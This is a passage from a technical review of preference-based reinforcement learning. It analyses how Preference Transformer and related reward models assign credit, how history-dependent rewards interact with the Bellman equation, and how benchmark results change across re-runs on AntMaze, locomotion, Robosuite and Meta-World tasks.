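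Gao and colleagues don't discuss double counting. They present the reliance on the dataset's futures as an advantage, because the unlabelled data should be closer to the policy's own behaviour than the labelled segments. This argument is reasonable early in training. Offline algorithms also tend to keep the policy near the dataset's actions, and a horizon of five steps limits how much poor behaviour later on can affect a reward. HPL's good scores suggest these problems are mild on the benchmarks, but the experiments don't measure them, and the prior stays fixed as the policy improves.

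Later work addresses related problems but not this one. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods often treat trajectories as if an optimal policy had produced them, which distorts the likelihood of the labels. They record which policy produced each segment and use this record in a regret-based model. Their experiments on six Meta-World tasks compare their method mainly with a similar one that lacks these records, not with HPL. *SP3O*, which has no reward model, bases its estimate of the future on the policy it is currently evaluating, so the estimate can change as the policy improves.

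HPL could probably use that idea with modest extra work. The conditional reward model could stay the same, while the prior would be retrained on futures from the current policy and the dataset's rewards recalculated. In the can example, the averaged reward for reaching would then rise as the arm learned to grip. In offline training, those futures would have to come from a learned model of the environment, and that model's errors would affect the reward.

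## Training a policy on these rewards

Preference Transformer calculates a reward and an importance weight for each step of a segment, but the policy trains on the reward alone. After fitting the model to the labels, Kim and colleagues use it to assign a reward to every step of the recorded trajectories. For step $t$, they feed in the states and actions from the last 100 steps ($t-99$ to $t$) and keep only the value $\hat r_t$ that the preference attention layer produces for step $t$.

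After the first 99 steps of an episode, every reward therefore comes from the last of the network's 100 positions. In training, the value at that position was one of a hundred combined into each segment's score, and its weight could be high in one segment and close to zero in another. The network uses the same parameters at every position, so some of what it learns about earlier positions carries over to the last one. But the labels compare whole segments, so the last value is never tested by itself.

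Kim and colleagues also rescale the rewards to make policy training more stable. Scale matters because implicit Q-learning (IQL) favours actions exponentially according to how far they exceed the value of their state. If all rewards were 100 times as large, the policy would imitate little except the very best actions. Preference Transformer's rewards do tend to be large, because its score averages them instead of adding them up. The published formula is

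$$\text{rescaled reward} = T_{\max}\times\frac{\hat r - R_{\max}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum episode length, and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the learned returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset.

This is probably a misprint, because it subtracts the return of a whole trajectory from the reward of a single step. With 1,000-step episodes and returns between 100 and 500, a reward of 0.5 would become about −1,249. Every step would get a similarly large penalty, so a hopping robot could do best by falling at once to end the episode. The robots trained on these rewards hopped well, which suggests the experiments used a different formula. Without the subtraction, a reward of 0.5 becomes 1.25 and the ranking of policies stays the same.

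### What the policy loses without the weights

A step's importance weight depends on the whole segment, including later steps. For example, a fall can lower the weight of a stride the robot took half a second earlier, so that weight isn't known when the robot takes the stride. The model could calculate a weight for the newest step from the window that ends there, but this weight wouldn't reflect anything that happens afterwards.

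A fixed dataset records what happened next, so one could calculate the weights afterwards. However, a step in the middle of a trajectory belongs to 100 different windows and can have a different weight in each. The weights would also reflect what the old policy did next. Hindsight Preference Learning has the same difficulty when it averages rewards over recorded futures.

Leaving out the weights can reverse a preference that the model has learned correctly. Here are two three-step segments:

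| | Rewards | Weights | Weighted score | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0, 0, 10 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Segment B | 5, 5, 5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5 | 15 |

The model predicts that 95% of people prefer A, but if each segment is a complete episode, an agent that maximises the sum of the rewards chooses B. For example, A could show a robot arm that waits for two steps and then drops a can into the bin, while in B the arm hovers over the can. The policy would then learn to hover, even though the labellers wanted the can in the bin and the reward model learned this preference.

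Steps with very low weights carry a further risk. A reward of 50 with a weight of 0.001 adds only 0.05 to the segment score, so training on the labels does little to correct it if it is wrong. But the policy receives the full 50, and because it is trained to seek high rewards, it may well find such steps.

Kim and colleagues don't report how often the weighted score and the plain sum rank a pair of segments differently. One could check this with the existing labels by adding up the policy's rewards over each labelled segment and counting the pairs in which the rejected segment has the larger sum. If that happens much more often than the model mispredicts the label, the missing weights are a likely cause, although the longer histories behind the policy's rewards could also contribute.

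Kim and colleagues suggest that future work could use the weights to choose more informative comparisons for people to label, or to make updates to the value estimates more stable. Both uses would still leave the weights out of the reward.

### When the sum of rewards still ranks policies correctly

Policy training can succeed without the weights in at least two cases. In the first, all weights are equal and each reward measures what its own step contributes, so the sum of the rewards ranks equally long segments in the same order as the scores do. The second is the last-step model described earlier, in which the newest value contains the score of the whole segment. The total of these rewards over an episode can be nearly right, even though 99 of the 100 steps behind each reward are already over. The calculation below shows why. It follows from how the window moves and is not a published result.

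Write $g_j$ for what step $j$ is really worth, and assume that the newest value is the sum of these worths over the window of $H$ steps:

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{j=t-H+1}^{t} g_j$$

At the start of an episode, the sum covers only the steps so far. With a window of three steps, a six-step episode might look like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
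| Worth of the step | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Reward for the policy | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 21 |

Step 3 is in three windows, so its worth counts three times. Step 6 counts only once because the episode ends before the window can move on. Away from the end, every step counts equally often, so the repeated counting multiplies each step's worth by the same factor and doesn't change which policy is best.

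Discounting doesn't disturb this result. If the episode ends after step $T$, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_t=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{j} g_j\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n_j}}{1-\gamma},\qquad n_j=\min(H,\;T-j+1)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of windows that contain step $j$. In an episode that never ends, the fraction is the same for every step, and the rewards rank all policies exactly as the true worths would. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 100$, the fraction takes these values:

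| Steps left, including the current one | 100 or more | 50 | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to the step's worth | 63.4 | 39.5 | 9.6 | 1 |

The last step therefore counts only a sixty-third as much as a step in the middle. This matters if episodes end at the moment people care about most, such as when a robot reaches its goal or falls over. The penalty for a fall almost disappears, although losing the rewards for staying upright still discourages falling if those rewards are positive. One remedy is to continue the calculation for 99 imaginary steps worth 0 and add their discounted rewards to the last real one. Every step then gets the full factor of 63.4.

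Rewards at the start of an episode can also be wrong, because the labels compare only 100-step segments and barely constrain the network's scores for shorter ones. If the network averages the steps so far, the first step makes up the entire score of the first window, half of the second and a third of the third. Over a long episode without discounting, the first step then counts about 5.2 times as much as a step in the middle.

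The calculation also requires the score to be additive, and it isn't if a fall makes labellers stop caring about the strides before it. In that case the moving window limits the damage, but it also limits what the policy learns about the labellers' view. A stride taken 50 steps before a fall has already earned its full credit in 50 windows that don't contain the fall, and it keeps that credit after the fall.

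### Late credit and the value estimate

Even when the rewards add up to the right total, much of the credit for an action comes late. A good stride raises the reward at that step and at each of the next 99. With a discount factor of 0.99, the credit arrives on average 41 steps after the stride, or about 1.2 seconds later in the videos. Most of the reward at each step reflects what the robot did earlier.

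Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, study a related problem in which the agent gets one reward every few steps, based on everything since the previous reward. They point out that if this reward is a sum of ordinary step rewards, the best policy needs only the current state. But they show that training can settle on the wrong policy if the value estimate depends only on the current state.

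In their example, each episode has two steps and starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A, the agent can take an action worth 1, which leads to state D, or one worth 0.01, which leads to state C. In B, its only action is worth -1 and also leads to D. The agent receives the whole reward for the episode in C or D, where nothing else happens.

The value estimate for D mixes the episodes that earned 1 with those that lost 1, so it is never above 0, even if the agent always takes the better action in A. The estimate for C is 0.01, so the agent switches to the worse action. It then loses 0.495 per episode on average, when it could have averaged 0.

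Preference Transformer's windows overlap, so an action affects the reward immediately, and this usually prevents the failure in the example. With a two-step overlapping window and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent would prefer the better action as long as it already took it in more than about 0.5% of its visits to A. But the problem comes back if the loss in B is 4 instead of 1. Here are the values in A if the agent always takes the better action so far:

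| | Reward now | Estimated value of the next state | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better action | 1 | −1.5 | −0.49 | 1.99 |
| Worse action | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

So a reward whose total ranks every policy correctly can still train a bad policy. This example depends on good and bad histories leading to the same state, which probably happens less cleanly with a robot's detailed state than with four labelled states.

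Han and colleagues solve the problem by using the history in the value estimate but not in the policy. They write the estimate as the sum of two parts, one for the history and one for the current state and action, and train the policy on the second part only. On simulated robots rewarded every 20 steps, their agents performed nearly as well as agents rewarded at every step. The method also beat the alternatives when successive rewards depended on overlapping stretches of behaviour.

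The same division would suit the window reward. If the score is additive, the earlier steps still in the window contribute the same amount whatever the agent does next, so the two parts separate exactly. Kim and colleagues did not try this. The value estimates in their main experiments depend only on the current state and action.

### Why rewards that need memory break the Bellman equation

The window calculation assumes that each step's worth $g_j$ depends only on its own state and action. That assumption fails in the key-and-treasure task, because the treasure is worth something only if the agent has already fetched the key. The policy itself may then need the history as input.

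Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values with some version of the *Bellman equation*, which for the best policy is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $s'$ is the next state. The equation is valid only if the current state and action determine both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next states. In the treasure zone, the agent's position determines where it can go next, but not whether it receives a reward.

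Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step in the treasure zone with the key and 0 without it, and it had the key during 30% of the steps that the dataset records there. An estimate based on position alone then learns a reward of 0.3. If the direct route to the treasure takes 5 steps, the route through the key zone takes 15, and the agent stays in the treasure zone forever, the values with $\gamma = 0.99$ are:

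| | Estimated from position alone | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 28.5 | 0 |
| Route through the key zone | 25.8 | 86.0 |

The direct route gets the higher value estimate because it reaches the same averaged reward ten steps sooner. An agent that sees only its position could still follow the better route if that route never requires different actions in the same position. But the agent has no reason to choose it, because its value estimate leaves out the benefit of holding the key.

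In an offline dataset, the averaging also credits the policy for histories it never had. Offline algorithms often combine the beginning of one trajectory with the end of another that passes through the same state. If the first trajectory went straight to the treasure and the second arrived with the key, the combination appears to earn the treasure reward without the detour for the key, even if the reward model scored both trajectories perfectly.

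Researchers call such a task a *non-Markovian reward decision process*. The next state depends only on the current state and action, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, but the reward also depends on what came before. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied such rewards in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) and a follow-up paper in 1997. State augmentation turns the task into an ordinary Markov decision process if one knows what to add to the state. Early and colleagues note that some methods learn what to add from data, but rely on a list of relevant facts for each task and on logical operators that describe the order of those facts in time. Recurrent networks rely less on such inputs.

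In the key task, adding the bit for the key to the state gives the treasure zone two values, 100 with the key and 0 without it. The Bellman equation holds for this combined state, and the route through the key zone has the higher value.

With Preference Transformer, the safest choice is to add everything the reward model can use to the policy's input, namely the previous 99 states and actions. For the Hopper robot, whose state has 11 numbers and whose action has 3, this increases the input from 11 numbers to 1,397. The policy doesn't need to look back any further. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* that the best policy never needs more history than it takes to determine both the reward and the next observation.

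The vector $x_t$ inside Preference Transformer is more compact, with only 256 numbers, but it may not contain enough information to predict the next reward. It is sufficient for calculating the current reward, because the layer that produces the reward uses nothing else. However, unlike an LSTM, which carries everything forward in its hidden state, a transformer reads all the steps in the window again each time, so $x_t$ can omit a fact that the network will use later.

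Memory would not solve the problem of late credit either. Ni and colleagues distinguish *memory*, recalling something from long ago, from *credit assignment*, working out which earlier actions led to a reward. A task can require long-term credit assignment but no memory. For example, if an agent receives the sum of ordinary step rewards at the end of an episode, the best policy needs no memory, but the effect of the first action on the reward may not show until the end. In their experiments, transformers let agents use observations from 1,500 steps earlier but did not improve long-term credit assignment. A transformer policy might therefore learn to fetch the key but still struggle to tell which of the last 100 steps raised its reward.

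### A test with history in the policy's inputs

In an additional experiment, Kim and colleagues gave both the policy and the value estimates some information about the past. The average scores fell for both types of history-dependent reward:

| | LSTM reward, current state only | LSTM reward, history added | Preference Transformer, current state only | Preference Transformer, history added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
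| AntMaze | 24.29 | 19.96 | 49.35 | 37.79 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 70.98 | 51.92 | 83.72 | 76.91 |

With Preference Transformer, the scores fell on seven of the eight datasets. On the medium-expert data for Hopper, the average rose from 69 to 80, but the standard deviation between runs was about 30 in both cases. Kim and colleagues suspect the scores fell because they left the settings of IQL unchanged, and those settings had been tuned for policies without history.

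This result is weak evidence about whether history helps, because according to a footnote, the only history added was the predicted reward of the previous step, one number in place of 99 states and actions. In the key task with the true rewards, this number would be 0 until the agent reached the treasure, with or without the key, so it could not help the agent decide whether to fetch the key. It would become informative only after the agent had spent a step in the treasure zone. A learned reward might indicate sooner whether the agent has the key, for example by rising when the agent picks it up, but the training does not require this.

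The choice of tasks further weakens the test. Ni and colleagues note that the common simulated-robot benchmarks need very little memory, since the state already contains nearly everything relevant. For example, the ant's state includes its position and whether it has flipped over. Even a perfect summary of the past might therefore add little, while the extra input makes it easier for the networks to overfit a fixed dataset.

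A better test would use a task such as Key, where the missing fact is known, and compare three agents trained on the same history-dependent reward. The first would see the current state, the second the state and the key bit, and the third the last 100 transitions, with IQL tuned separately for each. A fourth could use the history in its value estimate but not in its policy, as Han and colleagues recommend. If the fourth did as well as the third, the main problem would be the value estimate and not the policy's lack of memory. A simpler comparison could use the LSTM, because its hidden state is available at every step and Early and colleagues have already trained agents with it.

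### Training online

All the scores above come from fixed datasets. In online training, the reward model and the policy change together, and Kim and colleagues tried this only with the Hopper robot's multiple backflips. They followed PEBBLE, the online method that Hindsight PRIOR also builds on, and collected 100 new human labels every 10,000 steps. After each round, they recalculated the rewards of all stored experience. Three rounds were enough for the double backflip.

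The project page by Kim and colleagues compares this robot with one trained on a Markovian reward from the same number of labels. This robot does several flips and lands stably, while the Markovian one struggles to land. The paper differs slightly, reporting that the Markovian robot failed to learn the double flip. An unstable landing is visible in the robot's current state, so a lack of memory doesn't obviously explain it. The transformer for this task was also larger than the one in the main experiments. The videos show that Preference Transformer can work online, but not that its use of history caused the improvement.

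A year later, Verma and Metcalf wrote in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* that Preference Transformer "has not been extended to online RL". The backflip is an exception, but it is a single video demonstration without scores or repeated runs, so their claim is fair if it means that nobody had tested the model systematically online. They also object that Preference Transformer makes the reward more complex and ties it to one architecture.

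A complex reward model adds more computation in online training than in offline training, because the program must recalculate every stored reward each time the model changes. A Markovian reward is calculated from one state and action for each step, but Preference Transformer uses the 100 transitions that led up to it. After 30,000 steps of the backflip training, one recalculation processes about 3 million transitions, which a graphics card can handle easily. If the same schedule continued for a million steps, the 100 recalculations would process about 5 billion transitions in total. The program also has to store experience in its original order for Preference Transformer, whereas a Markovian reward can score each transition on its own.

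In online training, a policy that finds behaviour with a mistakenly high reward repeats it, so that behaviour soon fills the stored experience. People may then see it in the next round of comparisons and label it as bad. With a fixed dataset, IQL keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, which limits how far it can exploit the mistake, but no new labels arrive to correct the reward.

For history-dependent rewards, the correction works only if the labellers can see the history that matters. Early and colleagues' LSTM came to treat waiting at the treasure as having the key, and an online agent could exploit this flaw. A labeller who sees the whole episode can reject the behaviour because the agent never fetched the key. But if the clip begins after the agent has reached the treasure, waiting with the key looks the same as waiting without it, and more labels on such clips would not correct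 the mistake.

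## Policy results on control benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared policies trained with IQL on four kinds of reward: the benchmark's own, the sum model's, the LSTM's and Preference Transformer's. They labelled all the comparisons themselves and trained the three reward models on the same labels. The number of labels varied by dataset:

- AntMaze: 100 for each dataset from a medium maze and 1,000 for each from a large one.
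- Hopper and Walker2d: 500 for each medium-replay dataset and 100 for each medium-expert one.
- Robosuite: 100 for each dataset recorded by one skilled operator and 500 for each recorded by six operators of mixed ability.

Each figure below is an average over four datasets, with eight training runs on each. The AntMaze and locomotion figures are normalised scores, and the Robosuite figures are success rates in percent.

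| | True reward | Sum model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robosuite | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

Preference Transformer has the highest average of the three learned rewards in every row, and on locomotion it nearly matches the true reward. These averages combine datasets with very different results. On locomotion, 86% of its lead over the sum model comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where it scored 84.5 and the sum model scored 11.6. On the other three locomotion datasets, it led by 11 points, led by 2 and trailed by 1.

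The runs also varied a lot. If two models have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ runs each, the gap between their averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

The 11-point lead on Hopper medium-expert has a standard error of about 15 points, so it is little evidence of a real difference. The 1.9-point lead on Robosuite has a standard error of about 1.5. The AntMaze results are much stronger evidence, because Preference Transformer led the sum model by 14 to 46 points on the four datasets, and each lead is about three standard errors or more.

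These standard errors don't measure how much the scores would change with a different random sample of comparisons, because all eight runs on a dataset used the same labels. The change could be large with only 100 labels, as on the medium mazes.

### Scripted labels and a blind comparison

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from a scripted teacher:

| | Sum model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
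|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 |
| Robosuite | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 |

Preference Transformer's lead over the sum model almost disappears on locomotion and Robosuite, and the LSTM now does best on locomotion. Preference Transformer and the sum model nearly tie on locomotion overall, but Preference Transformer scored much higher on Hopper medium-replay (94 against 63) and much lower on Hopper medium-expert (39 against 80).

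With labels from a scripted teacher, Preference Transformer's lead on AntMaze is still 24 points, compared with 29 with human labels. The scripted teacher adds up Markovian rewards with equal weights, exactly as the sum model assumes, so a better description of the labeller can't explain this lead. Kim and colleagues suggest that Preference Transformer uses history to produce a better-shaped reward that is easier for a policy to learn from. If so, much of the AntMaze gain with human labels could have the same cause, and wouldn't show that the model had found the moments that mattered to people.

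Benchmark scores can also miss what the labellers wanted, such as a steady gait. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the AntMaze agents directly, without knowing which reward had trained each one. They judged 40 sets of paired trajectories, skipping pairs in which both agents failed equally, and preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer to those trained with either alternative.

Hiding the agents' identities removes a source of bias, but the judges had also written the labelling instructions and supplied the labels. They ran this test only on AntMaze, where Preference Transformer's agents already reached the goal more often. Walker2d would have been more informative, because the three rewards led to similar scores there and a viewer might still have noticed differences in how the robots walked.

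Kim and colleagues chose expert labellers because they expected crowd workers' labels to be noisier, and left crowd labels to future work. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected crowd labels for 30 tasks, covering more than 15 million steps, and filtered them twice to remove unreliable ones. They report that policies trained on this feedback are competitive with those trained on well-designed rewards. Good policies therefore don't require expert labellers, but the result doesn't show whether history or importance weights helped.

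### The locomotion gap in a later re-run

Gao, Fang and colleagues, who introduced Hindsight Preference Learning, trained their own versions of the sum model and Preference Transformer on the human labels that Kim and colleagues had released. This changes the locomotion results considerably. In each column below, the original score comes first and the re-run second:

| | True reward | Sum model | Preference Transformer |
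|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 83.1 → 97.4 | 11.6 → 64.3 | 84.5 → 77.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 73.6 → 107.4 | 57.8 → 86.3 | 69.0 → 78.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 73.1 → 82.2 | 72.1 → 69.5 | 71.3 → 64.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.8 → 111.7 | 108.3 → 90.8 | 110.1 → 102.2 |
| Average | 84.4 → 99.7 | 62.4 → 77.7 | 83.7 → 80.6 |

Preference Transformer's lead over the sum model falls from 21 points to 3, with a standard error of about 5. It also no longer nearly matches the true reward. Its average hardly changes, but policies trained with the true reward now score almost 100, so the original match was partly due to a low score for the true reward.

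The re-run also helps to explain the sum model's low score on Hopper medium-replay. In the original experiment, it averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30, roughly what one good run and seven complete failures would produce. It scored 63 on the same dataset with scripted labels. A mismatch between human judgements and a plain sum can't fully explain this gap, because Gao, Fang and colleagues' sum model reached 64 with the human labels.

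A more likely cause is that the constant added to every reward, which the labels don't determine, happened to make most rewards negative. Negative rewards can teach a hopping robot to fall early, which would fit the original pattern of a few good runs among many failures. Gao, Fang and colleagues prevented negative rewards in every model, but they acknowledge that this adds an assumption about the reward. They also made other changes, and policy training itself worked better in their version, since scores were higher even with the true reward, which needed no such correction.

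The re-run also gave Preference Transformer three layers instead of one and trained it for 100,000 steps instead of 10,000. The model's average didn't improve, but so many other settings changed that the larger network may still have helped.

The size of Preference Transformer's advantage also depends heavily on the algorithm used to train the policy. With AWAC in place of IQL, Preference Transformer averaged 79.1 on locomotion and the sum model 64.2. This 15-point gap is still less than two standard errors, since some standard deviations were above 40, but Preference Transformer may well be better on these tasks.

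The same table includes Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), which Hejna and Sadigh introduced in 2023. IPL has no separate reward network. It writes the reward in terms of the policy's own value estimates,

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

and puts this expression into the sum model, so that the preference labels train the values directly. Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. Hejna and Sadigh's own locomotion scores average 79.1, only about 5 points below Preference Transformer's original average, although IPL uses neither history nor importance weights. In Gao, Fang and colleagues' re-run, IPL fell to 68.1. Its results are therefore as sensitive to implementation as the others.

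### Manipulation tasks

Gao, Shi and colleagues included Preference Transformer as a baseline in their Meta-World experiments with Search-Based Preference Weighting. The table shows its success rates with scripted labels, in percent, and its lead over the sum model in percentage points:

| | 100 labels | Lead | 200 labels | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg-unplug-side | 32.4 | −0.4 | 32.4 | +4.0 |
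| Box-close | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Sweep | 0.0 | −40.4 | 0.0 | −23.2 |
| Sweep-into | 45.6 | +13.2 | 54.4 | +29.6 |
| Handle-pull-side | 21.6 | −8.4 | 24.8 | −2.6 |
| Dial-turn | 26.4 | −7.6 | 43.2 | −0.8 |
| Drawer-open | 72.4 | −20.0 | 83.2 | −11.6 |
| Lever-pull | 75.6 | −22.4 | 72.8 | −22.4 |
| Average | 34.4 | −10.9 | 39.0 | −3.5 |

Preference Transformer did worse than the sum model on most tasks. Its one clear success was sweep-into with 200 labels, since its lead with 100 labels was only slightly larger than the standard error of that lead. Gao, Shi and colleagues think the model's added complexity probably hurt it on the other tasks. The scores partly support this, because doubling the labels raised Preference Transformer's average and lowered the sum model's. But complexity doesn't readily explain sweep, where Preference Transformer failed in every run with either number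 of labels. Such a consistent failure looks more like a problem with its rewards for that task, or with the implementation, than bad luck.

Preference Transformer also trailed the sum model in Gao, Fang and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, by 23.5 points with IQL and 20 with AWAC. The two teams used different datasets and numbers of labels, so their agreement makes this the best-supported result among the re-runs. It is also plausible, because the scripted labels follow a plain sum. The sum model already has the right form, while a more flexible model has more to learn from the same data. However, the result is not a general rule, since Preference Transformer kept its large lead on AntMaze with scripted labels.

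Liu and colleagues report much higher scores for Preference Transformer on four Meta-World tasks in PEARL, where it averaged 91.7% against IPL's 82.9%. They did not test the sum model, so these scores don't conflict with the sum model's lead in the other two studies. Scores on the same task can vary widely between studies. On sweep-into, Preference Transformer's success rate was 46% and 54% in Gao, Shi and colleagues' experiments, 10% in Gao, Fang and colleagues' AWAC runs, and 86% in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

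More labels explain some of this, since Liu and colleagues used 1,000 for sweep-into. The recorded behaviour also differs. Gao, Shi and colleagues used experience stored while agents were learning. Liu and colleagues did too, but their agents had trained with PEBBLE on thousands of scripted preference labels. The dataset in Gao, Fang and colleagues' experiments is an equal mixture of four kinds of trajectory:

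- noisy expert attempts at the task;
- noisy expert attempts at other versions of it, with the objects in different places;
- noisy expert behaviour from different tasks;
- random actions.

A policy has far more useful behaviour to imitate in some of these datasets than in others.

On Robosuite, Liu and colleagues' results can be set beside the original ones more directly. They started from the released Preference Transformer code and used recordings from the same six operators, 500 scripted labels and 100-step segments, as Kim and colleagues had. Preference Transformer's success rate was still much lower:

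| | Kim and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | IPL in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 93.0 | 68.8 | 92.4 |
| Moving a can | 55.3 | 35.6 | 50.8 |

The drops of 24 and 20 points are far larger than the 2-point lead on Robosuite that Kim and colleagues reported with human labels. IPL also did better than Preference Transformer on both tasks. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which method is better because of training differences that neither set out to study.

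How people supply the labels can matter more than the architecture. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes LiRE, a method in which people compare pairs of segments as usual (first better, second better or equal), but their answers are used to place the segments in a ranked list. The list indicates how far apart two segments are in quality, which separate comparisons of random pairs don't. In Gao, Shi and colleagues' experiments, LiRE averaged 54% with 100 labels and 56% with 200, well above both Preference Transformer and the sum model. But building a ranked list requires choosing the pairs in sequence, so LiRE can't be applied to random pairs that people have already labelled.

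Meta-World provides less evidence from human labels. With 200 human labels, Preference Transformer succeeded in 19% of attempts at box-close, compared with 1% with scripted labels, and 39% at sweep-into, compared with 54%. The test didn't include a sum model, so it can't show whether Preference Transformer does better relative to one when people make the choices.

### The missing ablation

Where Preference Transformer does score higher, three things could be responsible: history, importance weights, or a larger and different network. The available comparisons each change more than one thing, or use weights from another source:

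| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum model to LSTM (Kim and colleagues) | Adds history and a recurrent network | AntMaze +4, locomotion +9, Robosuite −4 |
| LSTM to Preference Transformer (Kim and colleagues) | Adds weights, and attention in place of recurrence | AntMaze +25, locomotion +13, Robosuite +6 |
| Preference Transformer to its PEARL variant (Liu and colleagues) | Removes the weights, but adds a reward variance and deeper output networks | Average success 71% to 78% |
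| Equal weights to unequal ones (Gao, Shi and colleagues) | Adds weights from an expert demonstration to a Markovian reward | Higher success |

Both models in the AntMaze comparison use history, so the 25-point gain could come from the importance weights. It could also come from the transformer's more direct access to earlier steps, or from a difference in how easily the two networks train on a few hundred labels.

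The PEARL variant comes closest to the missing test. Liu and colleagues kept the causal transformer but replaced the preference attention layer with their mean and variance networks. Success rose on nearly every pair of tasks, so a transformer without importance weights can train good policies. But about a quarter of the transferred labels in this comparison were wrong, and the variance was meant to handle such errors. Removing the weights could therefore have helped, made no difference, or done harm that the variance outweighed.

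Gao, Shi and colleagues' gains came from demonstration-based weights, so they don't show that Preference Transformer learns good weights from preference labels alone.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published comparison of the same transformer with and without learned importance weights, so the effects of history, weights and network size on the scores remain confounded. For Hopper, the sum model's network has about 70,000 parameters, while in a standard transformer with 256-dimensional embeddings, the attention matrices of the causal layer and the preference attention layer alone have about 390,000.

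Four versions of one network would separate history from weights:

| | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | Sum model with a transformer | Markovian reward with weights |
| Steps so far | History-dependent reward without weights | Preference Transformer |

Masking the causal transformer so that each step attends only to its own state and action would remove history, and fixing the weights at $1/H$ would remove the learned weighting. All four versions would otherwise use the same layers, labels and IQL settings. A difference between the columns would then measure the effect of learned weights, and a difference between the rows the effect of history. Comparing the top-left version, which has neither, with the ordinary sum model would indicate how much the choice of network matters by itself.

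This would take little compute. Running four versions on four AntMaze datasets, with eight runs each, would take about 150 hours, or six days, on one consumer graphics card, at a little over an hour per run. If each run also used a new sample of labelled pairs, the error estimates would include the variation due to which pairs were sampled, but this would require more labels.

Segment length and the number of labels need separate tests. Kim and colleagues used 100-step segments throughout and Liu and colleagues used 50-step segments on Meta-World, but their tasks and label counts also differed. Shorter segments should favour the sum model, because credit is divided among fewer timesteps. The effect of more labels is harder to predict. Preference Transformer improved when Gao, Shi and colleagues raised the number of labels from 100 to 200, but it trailed badly with 500 labels in Gao, Fang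 and colleagues' experiments. It led on the medium AntMaze mazes with 100 labels.

Wide variation between runs makes small studies unreliable for all of these questions. On a door-closing task with transferred labels, Preference Transformer averaged 59.6% success in Liu and colleagues' experiments, with a standard deviation of 49.1. That is about as large as a standard deviation can be at this average, so some runs succeeded almost every time and others almost never. Reporting each run's score would be more informative than reporting the average, because hardly any run scored near it.

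### Datasets that hardly test the reward

A high policy score is evidence of a good reward only if a bad reward would have led to a lower score. Gao, Shi and colleagues avoided D4RL, the source of the AntMaze and locomotion data, for their main experiments because bad rewards can also lead to high scores there. They cite Shin, Dragan and Brown, who found in 2023 that trivial reward functions were enough to train good policies on many offline benchmarks. In the same year, Li and colleagues reported in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that policies could perform well even when the reward was zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward.

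Part of the reason is that episodes can end early. Suppose a robot gets the same reward at every step until it falls, whatever else it does. With $\gamma=0.99$, its discounted return is:

| Reward per step | Falls after 50 steps | Falls after 200 steps | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 39.5 | 86.6 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −39.5 | −86.6 | −100 |

A constant reward of +1 contains no information about moving forward, but it favours staying upright. In the Hopper and Walker2d data, the robots that stay upright longest will often also move forward well, because both come from a better policy. An agent trained with the constant reward can therefore get a high benchmark score for moving forward by imitating these robots.

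With a constant reward of zero, IQL weights all recorded actions equally, so it imitates the whole dataset. This can work well if much of the data comes from an expert.

A reward of −1 should make falling attractive, but offline algorithms can prevent this by avoiding actions the data don't cover. If the recorded robots rarely fall, an agent that stays close to their behaviour will rarely fall either. Li and colleagues attribute the survival instinct to this caution combined with the way people usually collect data. The protection is weaker when the dataset contains many falls. Hopper medium-replay probably does, because it includes a policy's early attempts, and this may be why negative rewards could do so much damage there.

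The original scores suggest which datasets are affected. The true reward, the sum model, the LSTM and Preference Transformer all scored between 107.8 and 110.4 on Walker2d medium-expert, and between 71 and 77 on Walker2d medium-replay. On the cube-lifting data from six operators, all four had success rates between 87% and 91%. Perhaps every model learned a good reward for these tasks, or almost any reward would have worked. Either way, the scores can't show which model assigns credit better.

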